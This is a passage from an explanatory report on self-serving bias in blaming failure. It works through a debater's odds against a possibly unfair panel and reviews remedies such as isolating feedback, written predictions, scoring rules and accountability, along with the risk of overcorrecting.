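| Panel | Each loss multiplies her odds by | A wish cancels this if it multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| The old panel, once she is sure it is unfair | 0.88 | 1.14 |
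| A new panel each time | 0.59 | 1.68 |
| A panel that she knows is fair | 0.50 | 2 |

In the earlier example, her wish doubled her odds, so she would not learn from her losses even if she knew the panel was fair.

### Remedies

Feedback that isolates one cause should help, and there is some evidence for this from studies of blame. After Hurricane Katrina, people judged officials in a more principled way when they saw the officials' job titles. In the Bonn guessing game, overconfident players estimated the hidden number more accurately when the feedback no longer depended on their latest guesses.

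Such feedback may not prevent overconfidence. The store managers were overconfident even though their company measured profits in a way that accounted for each store's location and other characteristics. However, their ranks also depended partly on a senior manager's evaluation and on how nearby stores performed, so they could still blame other people. Since every manager received the same feedback, the study can't show whether they would have been even more overconfident without it.

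In theory, changing partners or settings should also help, as the example of the debater's new panel illustrates. About 48% of the store managers had worked in more than one store, but their moves were not part of an experiment, so their overconfidence is weak evidence about whether moving helps. Drobner and Orhun's planned experiment on changing managers should provide better evidence. People may also be reluctant to move, like the students who were too hesitant to switch their human partners.

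Someone who can't move can write down her predictions and possible excuses before the result. If the debater records a 20% suspicion of the panel and her reason for it, she can't later base that figure on her losses. Arithmetic supports this remedy more than experiments about blame do. Stating a belief beforehand isn't enough, since Zimmermann's students gave a numerical estimate and had to repeat the news after hearing it, yet its effect still faded. A written record would probably help most if people had to reread it before judging themselves again.

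Scoring people's forecasts gives them a reason to be accurate, but the reason can be very weak. Zimmermann paid for estimates by a common formula:

payment in euros = 2 − 2 × (result − stated probability)²

The result is 1 if the student is in the top half and 0 if not. A student who believed her chance was 40% but said 60% would lose only 8 cents on average. Only one of the seven parts of the session counted for payment, which reduced her expected loss to about one cent.

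The €50 reward was large enough to matter, but people earned it by recalling something they had once known. In Engelmann and his colleagues' experiments, too, higher pay reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. Paying the debater won't help her work out whether her panel was biased if she has no more evidence to examine. Scores may therefore do more to stop people forgetting a failure than to make them divide the blame for it fairly. Scores would test an excuse directly only if people also had to forecast something about the conditions, such as whether an independent review would find the panel biased.

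People can also make themselves accountable by agreeing in advance to justify their judgments to someone else. *Hidden Consequences of the Group Serving Bias* (Goncalo and Duguid, 2008) cites work by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that people who expect to answer for their actions think harder and consider more points of view. The timing probably matters, because someone who has to explain a failure only after it has happened may put the extra thought into a better excuse. Goncalo and Duguid recall that Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron, took credit for its values while it prospered, then said after its collapse that those closest to him had duped him.

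The audience probably matters too. Schwardmann and van der Weele found that people became more confident when they expected to persuade others that they had done well, so having to answer to listeners who reward confidence could make the bias worse. In Goncalo and Duguid's experiments, groups that credited their past success to particular members later considered more alternatives than groups that credited the team as a whole. The researchers did not expect the same after failure, because groups tend to blame failure on outside causes.

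### Taking too much blame

Someone who knows about the bias may overcorrect. If the debater decides never to blame a panel, she will be 7% confident in her method after five losses, instead of 39%. The lower figure would be right if an inquiry had cleared the judges, but nobody has investigated them. Similarly, if the investor from the start of the report counts every loss twice to be safe, she will be 28% confident in her method after five wins and five losses, when she should be 75% confident.

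In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, an able person's self-doubt can last because she may stay in a bad workplace and never find out how well she could do elsewhere. Lower confidence can also reduce effort, as it did when Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch told overconfident workers their true productivity.
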